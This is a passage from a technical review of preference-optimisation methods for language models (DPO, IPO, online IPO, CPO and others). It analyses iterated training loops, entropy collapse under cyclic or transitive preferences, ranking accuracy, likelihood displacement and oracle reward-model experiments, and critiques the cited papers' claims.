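The bound also overstates the importance of on-policy sampling. It is uninformative at λ = 0, yet in the two-response example the policy concentrates just as much at λ = 0 as at any other value. On-policy sampling affects the result only by changing which opponents the responses are compared with. Chen and colleagues prove that a shift towards higher-ranked opponents widens the gap between two responses if the better one's advantage is concentrated against those opponents. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example with 70% win rates between neighbours, IPO's target at β = 0.1 gave A a probability of 84% under even sampling. Sampling entirely from the policy, with the same uniform reference model held fixed, raises this only to 86%. Setting α to 0.9 instead raises it above 99.999%, so nearly all the concentration in this example comes from moving the reference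 model.

### What changes when preferences form a cycle

Now let response 1 beat 2, 2 beat 3, and 3 beat 1, each with probability 1/2 + a. With a uniform reference model and a uniform fixed source, the policy that gives each response one third reproduces itself in the next round. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable if

α² + a²·λ²/(3β²) > 1.

A policy that starts near, but not at, a probability of one third for each response then keeps cycling around that point. As response 1 becomes more common, response 3, which beats it, starts to become more common too, and then response 2 gains on response 3. With α = 1, this cycling happens at every β, as long as some responses are sampled from the policy.

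Repeated training can settle when preferences are transitive but oscillate when they are cyclic. In an example with three responses, the win rates are 70%, β is 0.1, the reference model is fixed and uniform, and samples come only from the current policy. If the preferences form a cycle and the policy starts at 50%, 30% and 20% for responses 1, 2 and 3, the most likely response changes from 1 to 3 to 2 and back to 1 within four rounds, and the swings persist. Reversing the preference between responses 1 and 3 makes the ranking strongly transitive, and the same loop then settles within a few rounds at 79%, 13% and 8%.

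Chen and colleagues also give a condition under which the loop converges to a single policy from any starting point, whatever the preferences:

α + λ·‖P − 1/2‖/(2β) < 1

Here ‖P − 1/2‖ is the spectral norm of the table of preference probabilities after subtracting 1/2 from each entry, which is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. Under the condition, each round brings any two policies closer together, so training converges to the same policy from any starting point. For the 70% cycle with β = 0.1 and a fixed reference model, the condition guarantees convergence when λ is below 0.58, and the instability result applies when λ is above 0.87.

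They call the norm a measure of how much the preferences can cause cycling, but it measures how far the preferences are from 50%. With three responses, it equals the square root of the sum of the three squared deviations from 1/2, so the 70% cycle and the 70% ranking have the same norm, 0.35. The condition therefore can't reflect the benefit of transitivity. It is also far from necessary for convergence, and convergence doesn't mean that the policy stays diverse, as the 95% limit in the two-response example shows.

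### Transitive preferences without the strong condition

Ordinary transitivity doesn't guarantee that the policy keeps changing in the same direction from round to round. In the earlier 51–60–99 example, response 1 beats both other responses head to head, but response 2 has the higher average win rate when response 3 makes up more than 2.5% of the samples.

Repeated training on the policy's own responses can reach that point without anyone choosing μ. With a uniform starting policy, α = 1, λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the first round gives responses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 22%, 76% and 2%, the reversed order that a single round of IPO produces. Response 3 then rarely appears in the comparisons, so response 1 starts to gain from its 51% win rate against response 2. Response 1 becomes the most likely response in round 15, and its probability then converges to 100%.

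Mixing in older data, one of the stabilising measures that Chen and colleagues recommend, stops a cycle from rotating but can also prevent this recovery and make the reversed order permanent. If half the samples come from a uniform fixed source, response 3 always makes up at least one sixth of them. Response 2 then gains on response 1 in every round, and with α = 1 the policy's probability of response 2 approaches 1. Response 1 would win only if λ were above 92.5%.

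### The HelpSteer simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the loop on preference tables built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which annotators scored 35,331 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses for each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five attributes at random and set the preference probability to the logistic function of the difference in scores on that attribute. This gave 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 with cycles. They ran the IPO update for 3,000 rounds on each table, starting from a uniform policy.

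On the cyclic tables, the average size of the swings increased with α and with 1/β, although it varied a lot between tables. On the strongly transitive tables, the final entropy dropped to nearly zero as either quantity increased. Oscillation and collapse can therefore occur outside the symmetrical examples in the proofs. But the simulation used a formula with four probabilities, not a language model.

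The counts are also weak evidence of how common cycles are in people's preferences, because nobody compared two responses. The 118 cycles appeared because Chen and colleagues picked an attribute at random for each pair, so one pair might be judged on correctness and the next on verbosity. If they had used the same attribute for every pair, each table would have followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no cycles. People may switch criteria in this way, but the random choice doesn't show how often they do.

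The tables that Chen and colleagues excluded may be more interesting for the question of transitivity. They dropped every table that was neither cyclic nor strongly transitive, which removed 2,455 tables, or about a third. Preferences among four responses always have a consistent ordering if they contain no cycle, so these tables must be transitive but not strongly transitive. The simulation therefore doesn't cover the transitive cases in which the loop could settle on the wrong response.

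The main runs also kept λ at 0.5 and varied only α and β. Chen and colleagues report the results in terms of λ/β, although doubling λ and halving β have different effects. In the update rule, 1/β multiplies the whole win rate, while λ affects only the choice of opponents. In a smaller test on one table of each kind, they varied all three settings separately and replaced the exact probabilities with estimates from five simulated comparisons per pair. Convergence, collapse and oscillation all still occurred. Each run kept the same estimates throughout, so the test didn't include the fresh labelling noise that a real loop would have in every round.

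### The same loop with DPO

In the DPO update, fitted Bradley-Terry rewards replace the average win rates. Chen and colleagues prove the same kinds of result for DPO: the policy collapses under strict strong transitivity, rotates under a symmetrical cycle, and converges when the updates are weak enough. Their DPO bound includes the term for the original reference model that the IPO bound omits.

DPO concentrates faster than IPO at the same β. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so a given difference in average win rates requires a difference in fitted rewards at least four times as large. In the two-response example, each round adds log 4, about 1.39, to the log-odds, compared with 0.3 for IPO. With β = 1, the probability of the preferred response stays at 80% for α = 0 and tends to 99.9999% for α = 0.9. The condition for rotation is the IPO condition with β divided by four.

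The convergence guarantee for DPO is too weak to be useful at ordinary settings. With four responses, a uniform fixed source, λ = 0.5 and a fixed reference model, it requires β above 128. The corresponding threshold for IPO is at most 0.375. This gap may come mostly from the method of proof. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the fitted rewards don't depend on the sampling distribution, so λ has no effect on the DPO loop. For every α below 1, the loop converges to the RLHF solution with β·(1−α) in place of β.

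All of this assumes that the loss has a finite minimum in each round. With one label per pair, the DPO loss has none, so the outcome would also depend on the number of training steps in each round.

### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, sample new pairs from the current policy at every training step and keep the reference model fixed. Their online IPO applies the ordinary IPO loss to these pairs. It has no separate rounds, but where it comes to rest, it satisfies the same equation as the loop with α = 0 and λ = 1:

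π(i) ∝ π_ref(i)·exp(w_i(π)/β)

The policy appears on both sides because the opponents come from the policy. Calandriello and colleagues prove that this point is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither can do better by changing alone. Each policy is rewarded for winning comparisons and subject to a KL penalty. They also prove that online IPO's average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, where a policy improves against a copy of itself.

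Online IPO therefore has a different target from IPO on a fixed dataset. In the 51–60–99 example at β = 0.1, IPO on a fixed, evenly sampled dataset strongly favours response 2. Online IPO gives responses 1 and 2 just under 49% each, because response 3 has almost disappeared from the comparisons. At β = 0.05, online IPO gives response 1 54% and response 2 45%. When there are only two responses, the two targets are the same.

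Online DPO doesn't have this link to the game. Under Bradley-Terry preferences, the RLHF solution remains a stationary point of online DPO. Calandriello and colleagues show that with two responses, this point differs from online IPO's unless people are evenly split between them.

IPO-MD draws both responses from a mixture of the trained policy and the reference model, proportional to π^(1−m)·π_ref^m, where m is the weight on the reference model. With m = 0 it is online IPO, and with m = 1 it compares only responses from the reference model. The mixture, not the trained policy, is then the Nash equilibrium for a game with the larger penalty β/(1−m). There is no efficient way to sample whole responses from this mixture, so Calandriello and colleagues mix the two models' predictions one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative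 Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea by sampling from a running average of the model's past versions, and reports more stable training than with samples from the current model alone.

Calandriello and colleagues compared the methods on summarising news articles. They trained a policy with 770 million parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter preference model labelled its summaries during training. For each loss they tried five values of β between 0.1 and 10, chose the best checkpoint, and repeated the best settings with three seeds. The table shows how often PaLM 2, a Google language model, preferred the summaries from the method on the left. Nash-MD-PG is an earlier reinforcement learning method for the same kind of game, and RL is ordinary RLHF.

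| | Online DPO | Online SLiC | Nash-MD-PG | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 59.4% | 60.8% | 77.8% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. The large margins over RL may be inflated, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the RL checkpoint by comparing it with the initial model, then chose every other checkpoint for its win rate against that RL checkpoint.

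The Nash equilibrium doesn't explain IPO's lead well, because IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG converge to the same policy when β and m are the same, yet IPO-MD won 61% of their comparisons. The developers tuned the two methods separately, so their targets may have differed. A more likely reason is that IPO-MD learns from both responses in each pair, while Nash-MD-PG learns from only one, which can make its gradients noisier. The experiment also provides little evidence about collapse, since picking the best checkpoint would hide a run that deteriorated later.

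### When concentration is the aim

Low entropy alone is not evidence of a fault. If a mathematics problem has one correct answer, a policy that always gives it is a success, but it still meets the theorems' definition of entropy collapse, which depends only on how spread out the probabilities are. Each text also counts as a separate response under that definition, so a language model that always reaches the right answer could still have high entropy if it words the answer in many ways.

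However, the loop does not reach the optimum of the RLHF or IPO objective with a fixed reference model. The developer chose β to set how far the policy may move for a given gain, and a moving reference model replaces it with β·(1−α). This may be harmless if the developer chose β and α together by looking at the final model, but it is a mistake if β came from a single round of training. With α = 1, each round can also move the policy slightly further from the text on which the preference model is accurate, with nothing to pull it back.

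Concentration on one response is harder to defend when people disagree. In the two-response example, 20% of comparisons favour response 2, but after enough rounds at α = 1 the policy almost never produces it. Even a 51% preference eventually makes the policy choose the preferred response almost every time, because the strength of the preference affects only the speed of concentration. At β = 0.1, a 51% preference adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the preferred response in every round, which raises its probability from 50% to 99% in 46 rounds. A slight bias in the judge, such as one towards longer answers, would grow in the same way as a real preference.

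A concentrated policy also makes such mistakes difficult to correct. When the policy gives the same response 99.75% of the time, only about one in 200 pairs of samples contains two different responses and so provides a useful comparison. A loop that sampled only from its own policy would therefore need many samples to adjust if people's preferences changed or the developer replaced a faulty judge. Keeping some responses from a fixed source avoids this problem, but in the 51–60–99 example it also locks in the response that loses the direct contest.

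## Observation of trained models: wrong rankings and falling probabilities

Researchers can compute the probability a language model gives to every response in a preference dataset, before and after training. They repeatedly find that many trained models still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, and that training often lowers the probabilities of both responses. Neither result requires cyclic preferences, since both occur in datasets with one labelled pair per prompt.

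### Ranking accuracy in released models

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy in open models from GPT-2 up to models with 7 billion parameters. It used 1,000 examples from each of six datasets and calculated accuracy twice, once with the probability of the whole response and once with the average log-probability per token, which removes the penalty on long responses.

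The models are old, but two families can be compared before and after DPO. In the table, HH-RLHF contains conversations in which people compared two replies, and AlpacaFarm contains instructions with four human votes per pair. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | HH-RLHF, whole response | HH-RLHF, per token | AlpacaFarm, whole response | AlpacaFarm, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
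| Zephyr 7B after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |
| Tulu 2 7B before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 2 7B after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |

DPO changed none of these figures by more than 1.4 points. The whole-response scores are below 50% mainly because preferred responses tend to be longer. On a dataset of Reddit answers, the scores were about 24% for whole responses and 44% per token, an even wider gap. On one synthetic dataset, however, most models scored above 90% per token, including models without any preference training.

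The DPO target may rank some pairs wrongly, so Chen, Malladi and colleagues also calculated how often a perfectly trained model would rank pairs correctly. If a share α of voters favour the preferred response, the target multiplies the reference model's odds of that response over the other by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). For Zephyr on AlpacaFarm, with β between 0.01 and 10, the calculated accuracy was 90% to 100% when comparing the probabilities of whole responses and 86% to 100% when comparing probabilities per token.

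The whole-response figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote, counted as 99.9%, only doubles the odds. That could raise accuracy from about 42% to 90% only if, in roughly half of all pairs, the two responses started with probabilities within a factor of two of each other. This is rare for long texts. The distance between the trained models and their targets is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest, at least for large β.

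### How far a wrongly ranked pair has to move

Let c be the logarithm of the odds by which the reference model favours the rejected response. The trained model ranks the pair correctly once the margin h reaches c. Chen, Malladi and colleagues express this as a condition on the DPO loss, which must fall to

−log σ(β·c)

or lower. An untrained model starts at 0.69 on every pair. The table shows the loss it must reach at β = 0.1, and the training time t (learning rate times number of steps) from the earlier two-response model with free logits and plain gradient descent.

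| c | Reference odds for the rejected response | Loss needed | t needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.41 | 84 |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁸ to 1 | 0.13 | 420 |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 0.007 | 7,600 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ to 1 | 0.00005 | 1.1 million |

Large values of c are common because c is summed over tokens. A difference of 0.5 per token over 100 tokens gives c = 50. In one HH-RLHF example, the preferred response is a long paragraph of advice about choosing a VPN, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." For this pair c is 458, so at β = 0.1 the loss would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰. After training, the loss averaged 3.05 over three seeds, higher than its starting value.

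A Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on HH-RLHF. When its validation loss was lowest, fewer than 10% of the pairs it had initially ranked wrongly had switched to the correct order. The training loss had fallen steadily, mostly because the margin grew on pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was overfitting. GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern.

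IPO has a stricter limit. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by 1,000 to 1. At β = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, which multiplies the preferred response's odds by only 148. The odds against the preferred response fall to 6.7 to 1, leaving it with 13% of the pair's probability. The loss is then exactly zero, so further training would not correct the order. The target reverses this pair's ranking only if β is below 0.072. In general, a model with zero IPO loss ranks a pair wrongly whenever c, the reference model's log-odds in favour of the rejected response, is larger than 1/(2β).

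With exact preference probabilities, DPO at β = 0.1 would reverse the same pair if more than two thirds of people favoured the preferred response. With a single label, DPO's loss has no finite minimum, so training would eventually reverse any pair, but the table shows that this can take far longer than a training run lasts.

### Whether the order should change

A wrong ranking may be the optimum of the objective the developer chose, as in the earlier example of a reference model that favoured the rejected response 10 to 1. In the 1,000-to-1 pair, if 60% of people favour the preferred response, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 gives that response 5.5% of the pair's probability. Reversing the order requires a smaller β or a different objective, because better optimisation of the same objective won't change which response ranks higher at the optimum.

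How a model ranks two particular texts is also weak evidence of what it usually writes. Suppose a model gives the useless reply "You're welcome." a probability of 1% and divides 90% evenly among a million useful paragraphs. Each paragraph is far less likely than the short reply, so the model ranks every pair wrongly, even though it gives the useless reply only 1% of the time.

Training can also be valuable without reversing the order of two responses. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful response a probability of 40% and a particular refusal 0.04%, which is again a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If each response has its own logit, IPO at β = 0.1 reduces the harmful response to about 5% and raises the refusal to 0.8%, with the rest going to other responses. Ranking accuracy would not improve, although the harmful response is now one-eighth as likely. A 5% probability could still be high enough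 to be a serious problem, but judging that requires the response's probability, not its rank.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and their results show why. They had GPT-4 judge 500 of the Pythia model's responses at various points in training. Win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first, but later the win rate fell even though ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept decreasing.

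### Constrained preference optimisation

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, treat the wrong order as a flaw in the theory behind DPO. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair correctly, which requires

c < Δr/β

for every pair, where Δr is the difference in reward. If the condition fails, DPO can reduce its loss by improving on the reference model while still favouring the rejected response.

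The claim about equivalence is too strong. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix, the algebra that turns the RLHF solution into the DPO loss works whether or not the reference model ranks the responses correctly. With exact Bradley-Terry probabilities, the two methods have the same optimum in both cases. The paper's argument that the methods differ compares the finite RLHF optimum with the infinite DPO margin that results from having one label per pair. That margin is also infinite when the reference model ranks the pair correctly.

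Their practical point is sounder. Because DPO's push weakens as the margin grows, a preferred response that starts far behind may gain on the rejected one without passing it. With β = 0.1 and an initial log-probability gap of c = 6.9, the push still has two thirds of its initial strength when the two responses become equally likely. With c = 50, it has 1.3%.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. The log-odds under the reference model had a standard deviation of 46.7, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20. This average implies a reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that people favour the preferred response just 50.5% of the time. The reward scores therefore probably aren't on the scale that the formula requires. If people actually favoured the preferred response 75% of the time, Δr/β would be 11, and about 37% of pairs would still violate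 the condition, assuming normally distributed log-odds.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a reward for the log-probability lead of the preferred response to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss is

L_CPO = −E[log σ(β·h − m)], with m = γ·(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

With exact preferences, the best margin for a pair rises from Δr/β to (Δr + m)/β. In the 1,000-to-1 example with 60% support, DPO's target margin is 2.85 too small, so any m above 0.285 reverses the order. A large enough γ does the same for every pair in the data. With one label per pair, however, CPO has no finite minimum either, and m only keeps the push to widen the margin strong for longer.

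Taken literally, the formula for m doesn't work for long texts. If a response has a log-probability of −100, its term is γ times 3 × 10⁴³, and the push never weakens. A usable version presumably rescales the probabilities. When Yang and colleagues relate the loss to margin ranking, they use m = 2γ, as if both probabilities were 1. With their setting of γ = 0.25 and with β = 0.1, that would add 5 to the target margin.

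AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare a trained model's answers with those of a baseline. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour long answers. When training started from the ordinary Llama model, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.6% and DPO's was 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts, CPO scored 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals barely separated.

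The difference was larger when they deliberately made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from part of the data. They trained DPO and CPO on the rest. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4.1, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Share used to spoil the reference | Pairs violating the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
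| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO clearly performed better with a bad reference model, but correcting the order may not be the reason. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which replaces the reference log-odds with zero whenever they favour the rejected response. This is equivalent to setting m = β·c for each wrong pair, which is exactly the extra margin the pair needs. The simpler method scored 23.9%, while CPO scored 34.0% with the same judge. If the wrong order were the main problem, the simpler method should have done nearly as well. CPO was also sensitive to γ. Its score fell to 26.3% at γ = 0.15, and the value Yang and colleagues chose was the best of seven on this same benchmark.

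### Why both probabilities can fall

The DPO loss allows likelihood displacement because the margin can grow while the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses shrink, as long as the rejected response's probability shrinks faster. The gradient shows when training will do this.

Let g_w be the gradient of log π(y_w|x) with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l the gradient of log π(y_l|x). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters by η·s·(g_w − g_l), where s = β·σ(−β·h). For a small step, the effects are:

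change in log π(y_w|x) = η·s·(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(y_l|x) = η·s·(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

change in h = η·s·‖g_w − g_l‖²

The last quantity is never negative, so the margin does not shrink. But the preferred response becomes less likely if g_w·g_l is greater than ‖g_w‖². This happens when the two responses rely so heavily on the same parameters that the part of the update meant to lower the rejected response's probability also lowers the preferred response's, by more than the other part raises it. Both probabilities fall if g_w·g_l lies between ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖².

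If each response had its own logit, training on a single pair could never lower the preferred response's probability, because its log-probability would change by η·s·(1 − π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)), which is always positive. Likelihood displacement on one pair therefore depends on responses sharing parameters.

The effect is stronger when the two responses are similar, because a step that separates their log-probabilities slightly can move both a long way in the same direction. With gradients g_w = (10, 0) and g_l = (11, 1), log π(y_w|x) falls by 5 and log π(y_l|x) by 6 for each unit of margin gained. If the difference between the gradients is ten times smaller, with g_l = (10.1, 0.1), they fall by 50 and 51.

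The common part can also move up if the preferred response has the larger gradient, in which case both probabilities could rise. But under a softmax, less probable tokens have larger gradients, so as training suppresses the rejected response, its gradient tends to grow and a fall in both probabilities becomes more likely. The loss doesn't prevent this, because whatever the two responses share, such as the first ten lines of two solutions to a mathematics problem, cancels out of the margin.

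Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, give a different explanation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that the derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x). This ratio grows without limit as the probability of the rejected response approaches zero. They conclude that DPO increasingly suppresses rejected responses and loses the ability to promote preferred ones.

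Much of this imbalance comes from the choice of variable. The derivative with respect to a probability is the derivative with respect to its logarithm divided by that probability, so it becomes very large for any rare response. With respect to log-probabilities, DPO's gradients for the two responses are equal in size. Yan and colleagues argue that reward models avoid the problem because their gradients for the two rewards are balanced, but DPO's gradients are balanced in the same way with respect to its implied rewards. They also note that the token-level gradients of the two responses have the same scale. Their observation that paired responses share tokens and patterns comes closer to explaining the problem.

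One experiment showed displacement in a small neural network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were preferred and four were rejected, each starting at a probability of 12%, which left 2% for each of the other two. DPO first raised the probability of the preferred responses, but as training continued, it fell and the two responses outside the data became more likely. The effect was milder than when the preferred or rejected responses started at 2%, as they might if another model had written them.

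### How the losses differ, and what added terms do

The losses differ in how strongly and for how long they change each response's probability. In the table, the SLiC loss uses the preferred response for its imitation term, and u is the expression inside SimPO's logistic function.

| Loss | Upward push on log π(y_w) | Downward push on log π(y_l) | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β·σ(−β·h) | the same | never |
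| IPO | 2·(1/(2β) − h) | the same | at h = 1/(2β) |
| SLiC | 1 + λ, later λ | 1, later 0 | ranking part stops at a lead of δ |
| SimPO | β·σ(−u) divided by the length of y_w | β·σ(−u) divided by the length of y_l | never |

For a given pair and model, DPO and IPO lower the preferred response's probability under the same condition, because both losses give the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities equal weights with opposite signs. IPO limits the drop because it stops increasing the margin at a fixed target. If the first pair of gradients above stayed constant, IPO at β = 0.1 would reach its target margin of 5 after lowering log π(y_w) by 25. DPO would continue, and by a margin of 50 it would have lowered log π(y_w) by 250.

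With those gradients, SimPO raises the preferred response's probability if the rejected response is more than 10% longer and lowers it otherwise. Since preferred responses tend to be longer, SimPO can put more of its gradient on the rejected response than DPO does.

The simplest remedy is to add the imitation loss of supervised fine-tuning, −γ·log π(y_w|x), to the DPO loss. This adds γ to the upward push on the preferred response. At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO pushes with a strength of 0.05. In the example, γ = 0.005 is enough to stop the preferred response from falling, but it also halves the growth of the margin. As DPO's push fades, the imitation term dominates and keeps raising the probability of the exact preferred text in the dataset, even if that text was only the better of two poor answers.

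Yan and colleagues propose Flex-DPO, which uses a larger β for the preferred response than for the rejected one. With values of 0.1 and 0.08, the preferred response's probability falls only if g_w·g_l exceeds 1.25·‖g_w‖², so in the example it rises. However, the loss no longer follows from the RLHF solution, because the normaliser Z(x) cancels only if both terms have the same β. In their poem-writing task, performance was best when the rejected response's β was about 0.08 and got worse when they lowered it further.

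They also compared several losses on mathematics, using a 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table shows how many earned full marks.

| Loss | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| DPO | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Flex-DPO | 30.1% | 81.2% |
| IPO | 30.0% | 80.5% |
| SLiC | 29.3% | 79.7% |

The four trained models score within 0.8 percentage points of each other on 2,000 test problems from MATH, and the standard error of each score is about one point. These differences are too small to support Yan and colleagues' description of Flex-DPO as consistently better. Flex-DPO may well reduce displacement, but this experiment gives little sign that the reduction improved the answers.

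*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) protects the rejected response as well as the preferred one. Its loss combines three terms and uses no reference model. The first is the imitation term, with a weight of 0.1. The second penalises very low probabilities for the rejected response's tokens, so that training doesn't destroy grammar or reasoning that the two responses share. At the paper's settings, this penalty is about 0.01 for a token with a probability of 50%, 2 for one with 1%, and 18 for one with 0.01%. The third pushes the two responses apart, but only until the preferred one's log-probability is 1.5 higher, a probability ratio of about 4.5 to 1.

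This third term also addresses the ranking problem, because its push stays close to full strength however far behind the preferred response starts. However, without a reference model, the penalty applies equally to tokens that training has suppressed and tokens that were always unlikely, so it may teach the model mistakes from rejected responses.

Afanasyev and Iov report better results for SLIME than for DPO and SimPO on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used one random seed and a single setting each for DPO and SimPO, while SLIME has eight settings, so these comparisons can't show how much of the gain comes from preventing displacement. *C2-DPO* (Asadi, 2026) instead constrains how much probability mass can move between the preferred and rejected responses, and also reports improvements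 over DPO.

### When a fall is harmless

The most useful evidence comes from another experiment, in which Yan and colleagues varied who wrote the training responses. They had the 33-billion-parameter Baichuan2 model write eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 chose the best and the worst. In other versions, they replaced the preferred solution with the one supplied by the dataset, the rejected solution with one from a weaker Qwen model, or both. The table shows the results of training the 13-billion-parameter model on these responses with DPO. The changes are in average log-probability per token, and the score is the share of test answers with full marks. Before DPO, the model scored 32.2%.

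| Preferred from | Rejected from | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 37.1% |
| dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.05 | −0.31 | 32.9% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 28.3% |
| dataset | Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 26.8% |

The preferred responses became less likely only in the version that scored best. The same was true for the 33-billion-parameter model, although there the log-probability fell by just 0.003 per token. A fall of 0.05 per token makes the exact text of a 200-token solution about 22,000 times less likely. The model nevertheless solved more problems, presumably because it wrote other correct solutions instead.

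Yan and colleagues attribute the best result to the slow decline in the probability of the rejected responses. This explanation fits the first row but not the other three, where the version with the steepest decline scored highest. Differences in the training text are at least as likely to be the cause. A dataset solution may be correct but written in a style the model handles badly, and a rejected solution from a weaker model may contain errors that the trained model would never make.

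Even perfect RLHF training can lower the probability of the preferred response. Its target multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so the probability falls whenever the reward r is below β·log Z, which can happen when other responses have higher rewards. For example, suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model, β = 1, and the preferred and rejected responses have rewards of 1 and 0. The preferred response becomes less likely if the third response, which is not in the data, has a reward above about 1.49.

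| Reward of the third response | Target for preferred | Target for rejected | Target for third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 9% | 67% |
| −1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The probability of the preferred response should fall from 33% to 24% in the first case and double in the second. The comparison between the preferred and rejected responses is the same in both cases, so the DPO loss can't show whether a fall is correct or harmful.

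A fall is therefore harmless when the lost probability goes to responses that are at least as good, which is most plausible when a question has many acceptable answers and the model already writes good ones. It is dangerous when only a few responses are acceptable. For example, if the correct, preferred response to a multiple-choice question is the single letter B, any fall in its probability makes wrong answers more likely. Developers can tell these cases apart by sampling new answers from the trained model and checking their quality, which they can't judge from the log-probabilities of the training pairs.

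## Experiments in which one reward model supplies every label

Researchers can judge a model's new answers more easily when they know the exact standard of quality. To set such a standard, some train a reward model on human comparisons, freeze it, and use it instead of people to relabel every pair in the training data. The same reward model then scores the trained policy's responses. Researchers call it an oracle or gold model because they treat its scores as the truth within the experiment.

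Labelling every pair with one reward model comes closer than any other language-model experiment to isolating the effect of consistent preferences. If the reward model scores each response separately and the higher score always wins, the labels contain no cycles, and relabelling a pair always gives the same result. If a policy trained on these labels still scores badly, neither cyclic preferences nor annotator noise can be the cause.

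### Turning scores into labels

Researchers can draw each label at random with its Bradley-Terry probability, so the response with the higher score sometimes loses. Calandriello and colleagues also define their training data by random draws, but from general preference probabilities rather than scores.

The choice changes the target policy of both losses. Suppose the oracle gives summaries A, B and C scores of 3.1, 3 and 0. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, the RLHF solution gives the summaries probabilities of 51%, 46% and 2%. The table shows the policies DPO and IPO reach with even sampling and unlimited labels.

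| Labels | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| higher score always wins | no minimum, A tends to 100% | 45%, 32%, 23% |
| random draws | 51%, 46%, 2% | 38%, 38%, 24% |

If the higher score always wins, the labels don't show that A and B are almost equally good. IPO's target then depends only on rank, because a summary's average win rate becomes the share of samples that score below it, with ties counted as half. Randomly drawn labels preserve the size of the differences and give DPO the oracle's RLHF solution as its target, but they can be inconsistent. With one random label per pair, A, B and C form a cycle about 4% of the time, and three responses with equal scores would do so 25% of the time.

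With cycle-free labels, neither loss has its minimum at the oracle's own RLHF solution. A trained policy's oracle reward measures how good its responses are, but not how close the policy came to the minimum of its loss.

### Correct labels on a skewed set of pairs

The experiment by Fisch and colleagues fits this design best. They used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They trained an oracle reward model on these comparisons and used it to relabel every pair. They don't state the labelling rule, but the oracle scores each summary separately, so they presumably labelled the higher-scoring summary as preferred.

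The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs, where "longer" means at least 10% more tokens. Fisch and colleagues then built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, choosing the pairs so that the longer summary won in 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% of them. They didn't change any labels, so every label still agreed with the oracle.

The policies started from PaLM 2-XS, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Training lasted 10,000 steps of 16 pairs each, or about five passes through each set, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The DPO runs used seven values of β from 0.01 to 100, and the IPO runs used seven values of τ from 0.01 to 25, or β from 0.005 to 12.5 in the notation used here. The settings were chosen on validation data, so the results compare DPO and IPO at their best settings rather than at a shared β.

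The experiments compared both losses with distillation, which trains the policy to reproduce the reward differences of a separate reward model. That reward model was trained on the same skewed pairs as the policy, so it provided no extra information about the oracle. The experiments also tested an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different share of wins for longer summaries.

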